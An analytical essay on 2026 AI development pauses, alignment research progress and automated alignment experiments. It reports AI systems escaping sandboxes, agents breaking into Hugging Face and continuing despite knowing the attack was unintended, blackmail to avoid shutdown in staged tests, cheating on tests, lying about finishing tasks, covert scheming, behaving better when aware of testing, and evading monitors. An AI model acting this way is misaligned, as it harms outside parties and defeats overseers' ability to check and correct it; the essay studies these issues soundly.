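In 2026 developers stopped some of their work before reliable alignment methods existed, as the slow-down reply predicts. But these pauses lasted only days or weeks while other work continued, and most of them came after something had gone wrong.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. It later promised to slow down if every rival did the same, which the Tech Trenches post *Same Song, New Ticker* called "a pledge that never has to be kept".

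In July, employees of the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and one of Anthropic's founders, Jared Kaplan. They wrote that competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but didn't ask for an immediate pause.

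The pauses began the following month. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and shifted resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its models had also broken into other organisations' systems during badly configured tests.

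On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He did not propose halting training altogether, but leaving enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm it. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

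Eight days later, OpenAI had to stop again. A research model had taken advantage of a mistake in how its environment was set up and got partial access to the internet, so the company suspended training of its strongest models. Training resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its sandboxes, and then fixed the weaknesses they found. This improved the containment but didn't make the models more trustworthy.

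OpenAI also decided for itself when it was ready to continue. Earlier in the year, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had reviewed its internal systems and found other weaknesses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had told the groups it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the groups had not verified the fixes.

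At the end of September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Holding back a nearly finished product is costly. But Zvi Mowshowitz mentions in *AI #196*, his newsletter for Thanksgiving week, that OpenAI had by then released Astra 6.2, so customers waited only about two months for a newer version.

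### A delay without an incident

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's 30 November announcement of Anthropic's next delay. The company had postponed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security against theft before it went on.

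A company that stops because its own standards require it does what the slow-down reply expects of a wise developer. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and was transferring more than 100 other employees. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress on security by January, but Anthropic continued its smaller research projects, which he acknowledged would make up for some of the lost time.

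Outsiders could not check the delay. The Tech Trenches blogger points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original schedule or would see the training begin. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and was using its computers for the next stage of work. The blogger does think Anthropic postponed something, because its share prospectus of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there could have legal consequences. Meanwhile, Anthropic released new versions of two models on 9 November, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq ten days later.

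Anthropic also introduced a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research aimed at making later models more capable. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes this as an experimental first step towards slowing a process in which AI systems build their own successors. Safety research is exempt, and the company decides what qualifies.

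Amodei proposes addressing the problem of trust by placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with the same access as employees. They would check whether a company was following its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this in September and has begun working with such evaluators. If other companies did the same, each would have better reason to believe that the others were slowing down.

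It is less clear how much these delays hurt the companies. OpenAI said its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day its delay made headlines, although index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons.

### What governments agreed to

Anthropic and OpenAI both want governments to bind their competitors as well. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI systems can improve their successors. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, adds that companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training or releases. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how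 far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. He argued that large companies can afford audits and evaluators, but the many businesses that build small custom models can't. A law could partly address this objection by covering only the most powerful systems, although AI safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and modify.

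The American government has so far preferred promises from companies to binding rules. On 29 September, the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. Nobody can enforce it in court. Ya Libnan reported on 2 December that there had been no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay. In terms of the earlier calculation, each company was still deciding for itself.

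On 25 September the White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and to a channel for communicating about incidents. China confirmed both the next day but referred to an AI dialogue, according to the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The wording commits the two governments to exchange views but does not limit what either may build.

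Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that the American treasury secretary said the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He also said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. An incident channel and a shared principle could make later agreements easier, but neither lets either country check what the other is training.

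### How much of a lead is there to spend?

Without an agreement, the leader can still slow down until its rivals catch up, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". Amodei wrote in November that American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of each other, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would therefore use up much of one American company's lead over another, but at most a quarter of a typical American lead over China.

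If American companies coordinated, they could use their whole lead for safety. With a 12-month lead, they could stop for a year or work at half speed for two years. In both cases, their Chinese rivals would catch up when the American companies were a year behind where they would otherwise have been, so slowing down instead of stopping would spread the delay over a longer period without increasing it.

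Amodei wrote in September that even one or two extra years, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. By his figures, that is at least as long as the American lead. He wants to keep restricting chip exports to China, which might lengthen that lead. Chinese companies might also slow down if American ones did. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post suggests that Chinese companies have relied on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. If so, they would have less to learn from American models if American companies slowed down.

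Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, doubts in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that slowing down for a year or two would be nearly enough. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China, but he considers pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes developers can make it safe. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

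Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. Whether a pause like this is worthwhile depends on how likely others are to follow. The same commenter imagines a developer who expects an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds advanced AI quickly and 60% if somebody else does. Suppose the chance would be 90% if everybody slowed down. Dropping out for good would then make sense only if it had at least a two-thirds chance of persuading everybody else to slow down. Lifland's pause would be less risky, because the United States would start again if the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race.

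## How close are reliable alignment methods?

How long people would have to hold back depends on how far away reliable alignment methods are. The alignment-first claim also depends on this, because it holds only if the problem is unsolved but solvable. Extra effort would add little if researchers were about to finish, and if alignment were impossible, research would be futile and restraint would be the only option left.

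In the earlier model, *a* is the chance that reliable methods exist in time. It is the product of *q*, the chance that such methods are possible at all, and *r*, the chance that researchers find them in time if they are possible. Suppose Ana puts *q* at 0.5 and *r* at 0.2, while Ben puts *q* at 0.1 and *r* at 1. Both arrive at *a* = 0.1. Ana thinks research that doubled *r* would double *a*. Ben thinks more research can't raise *a* at all, because he already expects researchers to find the methods if they are possible. So two people can be equally pessimistic about alignment and disagree completely about whether to fund it. They would still agree about the value of restraint, because in the model it depends on *a* but not on how *a* divides into *q* and *r*.

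### Could alignment be impossible?

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that alignment is paradoxical. Developers use machine learning because nobody can list every rule a safe system should follow, but making the system safe would require examples that only such a list could supply. The argument is not decisive, because learning systems can often handle situations that were not in their examples. Software trained on photographs of buses, for instance, can recognise a bus it has never seen. The paradox does not settle whether a superintelligence would handle new situations as reliably.

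Yao adds five mathematical arguments. One is that safe policies have "measure zero" among all possible policies, where a policy is a complete set of responses to every situation. This means a policy picked at random would almost certainly be unsafe, but developers don't pick at random. Members of a measure-zero set can still be easy to find. For example, whole numbers have measure zero on the number line, but anyone can find one by counting.

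A better established result is that no program can tell, for every possible AI, whether it will ever do harm. Suppose such a checker existed. We could then take a harmless program that may or may not run for ever, and build an AI that runs it first and does something harmful if it finishes. The AI would do harm only if the program finished, so the checker would also reveal which programs finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that for every case.

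Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept this result but deny that it rules out aligned AI. No general method can determine whether every program finishes, but some programs, such as one that counts to ten and stops, clearly do. They argue that engineers could similarly build an AI entirely from operations already proven to be aligned, and require it always to stop, without needing a test that works for every possible AI. But developers train today's leading models instead of assembling them from proven parts, so this approach would require a very different kind of AI.

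Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, reviews many such results and reaches a milder conclusion than the title suggests. Großmann accepts that developers can solve narrow alignment problems under restricted conditions, and that worst-case proofs do not show that every system is hard to verify, but claims that nobody can guarantee alignment across all the situations a system might meet in an open world. One proposed alternative combines a model of the world, a precise safety requirement and a program that checks one against the other. Großmann replies that any resulting guarantee is only as good as the model of the world.

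Without a proof, developers have to rely on tests, which can't easily rule out rare failures. Suppose a superintelligence makes ten million decisions that could each go irreversibly wrong, and people will accept a 1% chance that any of them does. The failure rate per decision then has to be about one in a billion. By a standard statistical rule, *n* independent trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so developers would need three billion flawless trials to be that confident, under conditions that match real use. For similar reasons, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) treats a benchmark score of 99.9% as less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed. Bridge builders don't have to test this way because they understand why a bridge stands up, but nobody understands large AI models that well.

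None of this shows that *q* is zero. *The Control Problem*, a forum post, points out that "long-term safe" AI might turn out to be like the flying machine, which seemed impossible until somebody built one, or like the perpetual motion machine, which is impossible. The answer also matters for the slow-down reply, because MIRI wants development to stop until somebody has solved alignment, and if nobody ever can, that pause becomes a permanent ban. Großmann worries that waiting for a solution that may never come could delay other protections that people already need.

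### Success while people can still check the work

Researchers who work on current models report a good deal of success. In early 2025, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who had led similar work at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo about his worries. Companies had begun to rely much more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, and several models trained this way cheated on programming tests, lied or, in staged scenarios, blackmailed people to avoid being shut down. Looking back on 2025 in *Alignment is not solved*, Leike says the memo "didn't age well".

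Leike's main evidence is automated auditing. One AI model sets up a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that the target model can prevent only by harming someone, and tries to make the target misbehave. Another model grades what happens. By this measure, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the company's models from May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models also improved. Simple fixes worked surprisingly well. After Anthropic added a modest amount of training material about situations like the blackmail scenarios, misbehaviour in those tests fell to almost nothing. The drawback, Leike says, is that training a malicious version of Claude would be just as easy.

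But Leike describes all this as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Once models do things people can't follow, researchers will have to try to improve a score without being able to look at the answers or fully trust the marking. He calls this the hard problem of alignment and says it is unsolved.

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its alignment work, is more worried. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he agrees that most current language models are pretty well aligned. He uses his colleague Chris Olah's scale, on which alignment might be as hard as inventing the steam engine, running the Apollo programme, or solving P versus NP, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Hubinger thinks that if developers only have to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect, alignment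 is as hard as the steam engine, and he expects them to solve it. But he believes it could still be as hard as Apollo, and that recent success is little evidence against this because the difficult parts have barely begun.

One difficult part is the one Leike describes, supervising a system whose work people can't follow. The other is making sure that a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it goes on behaving well where nobody can check. At the start of 2024, Hubinger listed three ways in which this could fail and estimated the chance that each would be catastrophic:

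- Learning to predict text might by itself produce a misaligned system. He gave this 5–10%, and has since lowered it to 1–5%.
- Reinforcement learning might bring out a misaligned character from among the many that a model can imitate. He gave this 10–15%. Developers have met this problem, but so far in forms they could easily spot.
- Heavy training on long tasks in the real world might produce a system that pursues goals of its own. He gave this 20–25% and still finds it the most worrying.

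Suppose a company trains an AI to run businesses and rewards it for profits over many years. Money, influence and staying switched on all help it earn those profits, so the training favours a system that seeks them. If the system also has a goal its developers didn't intend, it has a reason to behave well during training so that the training doesn't change that goal. Hubinger wrote in November 2025 that developers had done little training of this kind but were clearly moving towards it.

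He concludes that developers may eventually have to get alignment right in one attempt, using a training procedure they trust even though they can't reliably evaluate the result. They could prepare with "model organisms", AI models that researchers deliberately give a flaw so they can study it. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* compares them to the fruit flies that biologists use. Because the researchers know the flaw, they can tell whether a procedure removes it. It is harder to know whether flaws that arise on their own would respond the same way.

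A reply under Hubinger's post disputes the idea that developers get only one attempt at alignment. The commenter argues that AI developers can learn from misaligned models as engineers learn from collapsed bridges, because progress is gradual and no new model will suddenly be able to overpower everyone. The commenter also argues that an aligned model can help align the next, only slightly smarter one, as in a proof by induction that starts from today's well-behaved models.

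Each handover in a chain like this must be very reliable. If each generation passes its alignment on with a probability of 0.95, the chance that ten handovers all succeed is about 60%. At 0.99 it is about 90%. Developers can retry a handover that fails visibly, so the danger comes from failures they don't notice.

### Ten failures in forty-eight hours

Leike's hope also rests on handing the problem over to AI. "Our job is not to align superintelligence directly", he writes. In his view, people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. Human experts could still understand the work of such a human-level model, and if people could in principle solve the rest of the problem, so could the model. By the end of 2025, Claude was already writing almost all of his team's research code.

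Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested part of this plan. They chose ten known alignment failures, each with several public benchmarks, and gave each failure to a team of five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents read earlier research, proposed ways to train the failure out of a small open model and tried them. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. A separate program scored the result and disqualified any method that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents had up to 48 hours, and they could not see the test questions or copy good behaviour from a stronger model.

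The score is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that a method closes. If a model is honest in 40% of cases before training and 70% afterwards, the method has closed half the gap. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so the agents couldn't win by doing very well on one test and ignoring another. The best methods scored as follows:

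| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it has shown it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answer | 60% |
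| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had not been told about. The methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and nearly always helped when another AI probed the trained model in open-ended conversations.

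For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The AI result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck.

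The AI's lead over human researchers on deception depends heavily on which results are compared. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the AI closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, compared with 20% for six human researchers. But the 85% comes from the winners of long searches, while the 20% is the average of the human proposals. The best AI method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

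Another part of the experiment was closer to the plan of using one generation to align the next. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap across the ten failures combined. The released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%. Sonnet's result is impressive for so little data, but the two models were close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on a general capability index, whereas a superintelligence would be much further ahead of the people supervising it.

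### Known failures and unknown ones

All ten failures had names, definitions and tests before the experiment began. The hidden benchmarks used new questions to test for these known failures. The results show that the agents learned more than the answers to particular questions, but not what would happen with a kind of failure nobody had identified in advance.

Chen and colleagues found that when the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvements didn't generalise even to other tests of the same failure. Fixing one kind of failure can also make another worse, so Sonnet had to work on all ten together. A harder test would be to hide one kind completely, fix the other nine and see whether the tenth improved.

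The experiment shows that fixing a failure can be quick and cheap once somebody can measure it. The difficulty is then in finding failures and building good tests for them. Anthropic took the same view after an earlier experiment with automated researchers, saying that the main bottleneck is now designing evaluations. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict new failures from those of earlier models. They expect the work to slow down when failures appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, because each test then takes much longer.

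Some alignment work has no good test. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute (2026), distinguishes "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies. Alignment research depends on a particularly difficult fuzzy task, which is judging whether all the evidence together shows that the next system is safe. The paper argues that automated research could get this badly wrong even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. People train the AIs that do this research partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain tend to be those that human reviewers miss.

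They also worry that separate pieces of evidence could be wrong for the same reason. Suppose five tests each have a 20% chance of passing a dangerous model. If they fail independently, the chance that all five pass it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But if there is also a 10% chance that all five rest on a false assumption that would make them pass the model, the risk rises to about 10%, some 300 times as high. AI models that do research are likely to share false assumptions too if they share the same training. Leike suggests having models repeat important experiments many times, which would catch one-off errors but not a mistake that every copy makes.

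In most sciences, later experiments expose mistaken conclusions. Physicists believed for decades that an invisible medium carried light, and gave up the idea when evidence contradicted it. But if people wrongly conclude that a superintelligence is safe, they may discover the mistake only when they lose control of it.

Human reviewers may struggle well before that. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three attempts at automated alignment research at Arcadia Impact. Each produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-filled code changes, and researchers who looked through them often came away with the wrong impression. The models sometimes cheated brazenly when told to raise a score. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had simply resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, and none of the methods the researchers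 reported as best came from cheating. Their monitor could catch the cheating partly because the agents wrote down what they were doing.

Leike says his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025 despite a lot of effort. He hopes to get around this because much alignment research is measurable, and automating even the engineering would make human researchers far more productive. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith suggests using automated researchers to test and improve the methods for evaluating work that people can't easily check. Both plans could start with AI that lacks good judgement, but someone would still have to decide when the evidence is good enough.

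### What if the model recognises the test?

Tests are also less informative if a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a study of this problem with Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The researchers were concerned about scheming, in which an AI pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing something else. As a measurable stand-in, they counted "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task.

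Researchers trained two OpenAI models to read a set of principles against deception and reason about them before acting. They then ran 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments that differed from those used in training. The rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the smaller o4-mini. In another evaluation, built from conversations typical of ordinary ChatGPT use, deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. The two tests measure different things in different ways, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, and OpenAI didn't fully understand why the second improvement was so much smaller.

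One possible reason is that the training also made the models more aware that they were being tested. To check this, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Covert actions increased when they removed thoughts about being tested and decreased when they added such thoughts.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 20% of tests, researchers will measure a failure rate of 8%. If training teaches it to recognise 90% of tests, they will measure 1%. The measured rate would fall eightfold, even though the model would still misbehave in 10% of the situations it takes to be real.

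OpenAI claims only that awareness of being tested could explain some of the improvement, and Leike has evidence that it isn't always the main factor. Anthropic removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 much more aware of tests, and the resulting model was both less aware and less misaligned. If awareness had been hiding most of the bad behaviour, the model should have looked more misaligned. Leike's best guess is that awareness plays a minor role compared with the real progress, though he can't speak for other companies' models. His team investigated this by examining the model's internals as well as its behaviour. Hubinger puts much of his hope in such methods, because a smarter model can get better at looking aligned without necessarily getting better at hiding its thoughts.

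### Better behaved and harder to monitor

The clearest failure of 2026 came in July, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Großmann recounts that METR called it a "misalignment incident" because the agents recognised that nobody intended the attack and carried on. One agent's reasoning included "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

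Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of cases. Großmann describes a study by Shen and colleagues in which groups of AI agents pursued business goals more effectively than single agents but behaved less ethically. Companies mostly test and train models one at a time, so an agent that behaves well alone may still follow a group that behaves badly.

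The incident is poor evidence for the hidden, patient scheming Hubinger fears most, since the agents wrote down what they were doing. But it shows that developers could not reliably keep even these agents within their instructions, months after audits had suggested rapid progress.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of its flagship model GPT-6 Astra, reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misaligned behaviour as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was better at staying within its authorised limits. But it was harder to monitor. It was less likely than Sol to reveal misconduct in its written reasoning, and when testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

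OpenAI stresses that the evasion happened mostly when testers asked for it, and that it found no sign of hidden messages in the model's reasoning. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that the model still seemed to struggle to conceal the reasoning it needs for complex tasks, and that OpenAI called the decline serious. Fewer warnings can mean that a model behaves better or that its misbehaviour is harder to see, and weaker monitoring makes the second explanation more plausible. By OpenAI's account, alignment techniques improved with Astra, but one of the main ways of checking that they work got worse.

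### Are the right people working on it?

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the present field can solve alignment, but they don't think it is impossible, since they hope that more intelligent people might one day solve it. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares called it "flatly false" that he was pessimistic because the problem was extraordinarily hard technically. A big reason for his pessimism was that almost nobody was working on the technical challenges he considered central, such as how to aim a very powerful system at any chosen goal. A few weeks later, he went through current research proposals and explained why he thought they neglected what he called the "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas and its alignment fails to keep up.

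A commenter who recommended Yudkowsky and Soares's book made a harsher version of this complaint under Hubinger's post. Hubinger had written that if he had to choose, he would probably pick what Claude 3 Opus would want after much more learning and reflection over what an average person would want after the same. The commenter thought Anthropic had come "not more than one millionth" of the way to that point. The comment compared alignment researchers to medieval alchemists and to the builders of BACON, an early program that looked for numerical patterns in data. BACON's builders greatly overestimated how close they were to an artificial scientist. In each case, nobody had enough authority to tell the optimists they were wrong.

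Hubinger replied that Claude would probably defer to some reasonable way of working out what people want. The response was that a rock with "just ask Evan" written on it would then do even better. Hubinger also said that the dispute didn't affect his main point, which was that people shouldn't conclude from Claude's good behaviour that alignment will be easy.

The comparison with alchemy is hard to test, because people also failed for centuries to fly before they succeeded. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* quotes critics who complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute. The optimistic commenter under Hubinger's post thinks that some of the older predictions have already failed. AI did not pass the human range of intelligence in minutes, and language models behave more like people than like ruthless optimisers. That should lower confidence in the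 older view, but it doesn't address Hubinger's main worry, which is about a kind of training that had hardly begun.

If Soares is right about where the field goes wrong, more money for the same kind of research would barely raise *r*. Somebody would have to recognise the neglected problems and persuade funders and laboratories to put capable people on them, which takes judgement.

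## Would extra time produce the missing methods?

A delay without safety progress only postpones the danger, so anyone who proposes slowing down needs a plan for using the time. Carlsmith goes through the options in an appendix to his March 2026 essay. He gives a numerical estimate only for improving human intelligence, which he expects to take more than a decade, but his reasoning suggests roughly how long the other options would take.

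### What could people do with the time?

Carlsmith thinks human researchers would need a very large amount of time to solve alignment if the problem is hard, because there are few of them and they work slowly. He expects automated alignment research to be much faster, since developers can run many AI researchers at once, provided the early successes carry over to harder problems. Any agreement to slow down would have to let researchers use models that are good enough at research, and leave enough computing power to run them, or it would rule out this faster research.

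Yudkowsky and Soares propose making people more intelligent before solving alignment, but their plan has several slow steps. Scientists would have to find a method and produce the enhanced people, who would then do the alignment research. If the method worked only on embryos, for example, the enhanced people would need about twenty years to grow up. AI could speed up the biology, but the enhanced researchers would still be few and think at the speed of a biological brain. This is why Carlsmith expects the plan to take more than a decade. He adds that highly intelligent people might seek power for much the same reasons as AI systems. Funders have begun to take some interest. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists a $2–4 million round for human self-enhancement and empowerment at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommended about $63 million in its main round that year.

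A brain emulation would be a working copy of a person's brain in software. Emulated researchers could run fast and in large numbers, as AI researchers can, but with human motives. Carlsmith thinks the technology is still quite far away and would take a long time to develop with human labour alone. He cites an estimate by Zanichelli and colleagues that fewer than 500 people work on it directly, so a much larger effort might speed it up considerably. AI could help too, but slow experiments on real brains would still limit progress. He therefore expects emulation to take longer than building capable automated alignment researchers.

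People could also use a pause to improve how they make decisions together, and only then choose whether to build superintelligence. Such a pause has no natural end, because it is hard to say when a society is wise enough. This makes Carlsmith wary of the idea, since getting wiser first always sounds sensible and it is easy to forget what is lost by waiting. He also thinks never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and that people won't have that choice anyway, because restraint will be too imperfect to last. Better decisions could still make a pause last longer and leave more time for other work.

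### Should technical work stop in the meantime?

In 2024 MIRI said that Yudkowsky and Soares thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. Some campaigners conclude that people worried about AI should put nearly all their effort into an international ban. Carlsmith thinks this makes sense only for someone highly confident that humanity will not survive without a ban that lasts several decades. He sees many realistic futures, some with much restraint and some with little, in which technical work improves the odds.

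His doubts about how long restraint can last support this. If a pause is likely to fail after a few years, a plan that needs twenty years of biology will probably come too late, while research on existing systems can start at once. Enhanced people might also have to experiment on real AI systems eventually, so the plan could postpone the dangerous part of the research without avoiding it. And technical work can strengthen the case for restraint, for instance by showing governments a system that deceives its testers. (Yudkowsky has elsewhere supported research on the inner workings of AI models, so Carlsmith allows that his position may be less strict than MIRI's statement suggests.)

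### Research against collapse

The following model treats a pause as a race between research and the collapse of restraint. The numbers are invented, and the letters have nothing to do with their earlier uses. While people hold back, reliable alignment methods arrive at a constant rate *r* a year, and restraint collapses at a constant rate *h* a year. A rate of 0.05 means roughly a 5% chance in any one year, or an average wait of 20 years. People succeed if the methods come first and fail if restraint collapses first. The chance of success is then

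*r*/(*r* + *h*)

Suppose *r* is 0.05 and *h* is 0.10. A hundred years of waiting, added up across many imaginary worlds, would then include about five arrivals and ten collapses. Five of those fifteen outcomes are successes, so the chance of success is one third. The average wait until either an arrival or a collapse is 1/0.15, or a little under seven years.

| | *r* | *h* | Chance that methods come first |
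|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.05 | 0.10 | 33% |
| Research goes twice as fast | 0.10 | 0.10 | 50% |
| Restraint is half as likely to collapse | 0.05 | 0.05 | 50% |
| Both | 0.10 | 0.05 | 67% |
| Research gets nowhere | 0 | 0.05 | 0% |
| Restraint never collapses | 0.05 | 0 | 100% |

The odds of success are *r* to *h*, which is 1 to 2 at the start. Doubling *r* or halving *h* doubles the odds to 1 to 1. Doing both raises them to 2 to 1, because the two effects multiply.

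Each side of the debate is right at one extreme. If *r* is zero, restraint that can fail is not enough, although it might last a long time (a century on average if *h* is 0.01). If *h* is zero, restraint lasts forever and people avoid losing control even if nobody finds the methods. Carlsmith's doubts about whether restraint can last for decades are a reason to think *h* is well above zero, and no one has shown that *r* is zero.

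Some pauses have a planned length. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives the time available for safety work at each level of political will. The next table shows the chance that the missing methods arrive within each period, both at the starting rate of research and at ten times that rate.

| Plan | Time for safety work | If *r* = 0.05 | If *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
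| A: strong international cooperation | 10 years | 39% | 99% |
| B: the US government secures a lead | 1–3 years | 5–14% | 39–78% |
| C: the leading company uses its own lead | 2–9 months | 1–4% | 8–31% |

At the slower rate, even a determined American government would probably run out of time. If research went ten times as fast, one year would produce as much as ten years at the slower rate, so a lot depends on whether AI can safely do the research.

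### Could a pause slow research more than it slows the danger?

The model also applies when nobody is pausing, if *h* is the rate at which somebody builds a dangerous system without the methods. A pause lowers *h* but may also lower *r*, so it improves the chance of success only if it cuts *h* by a larger factor than *r*. If it halves both, the chance of success stays the same and either outcome takes twice as long on average.

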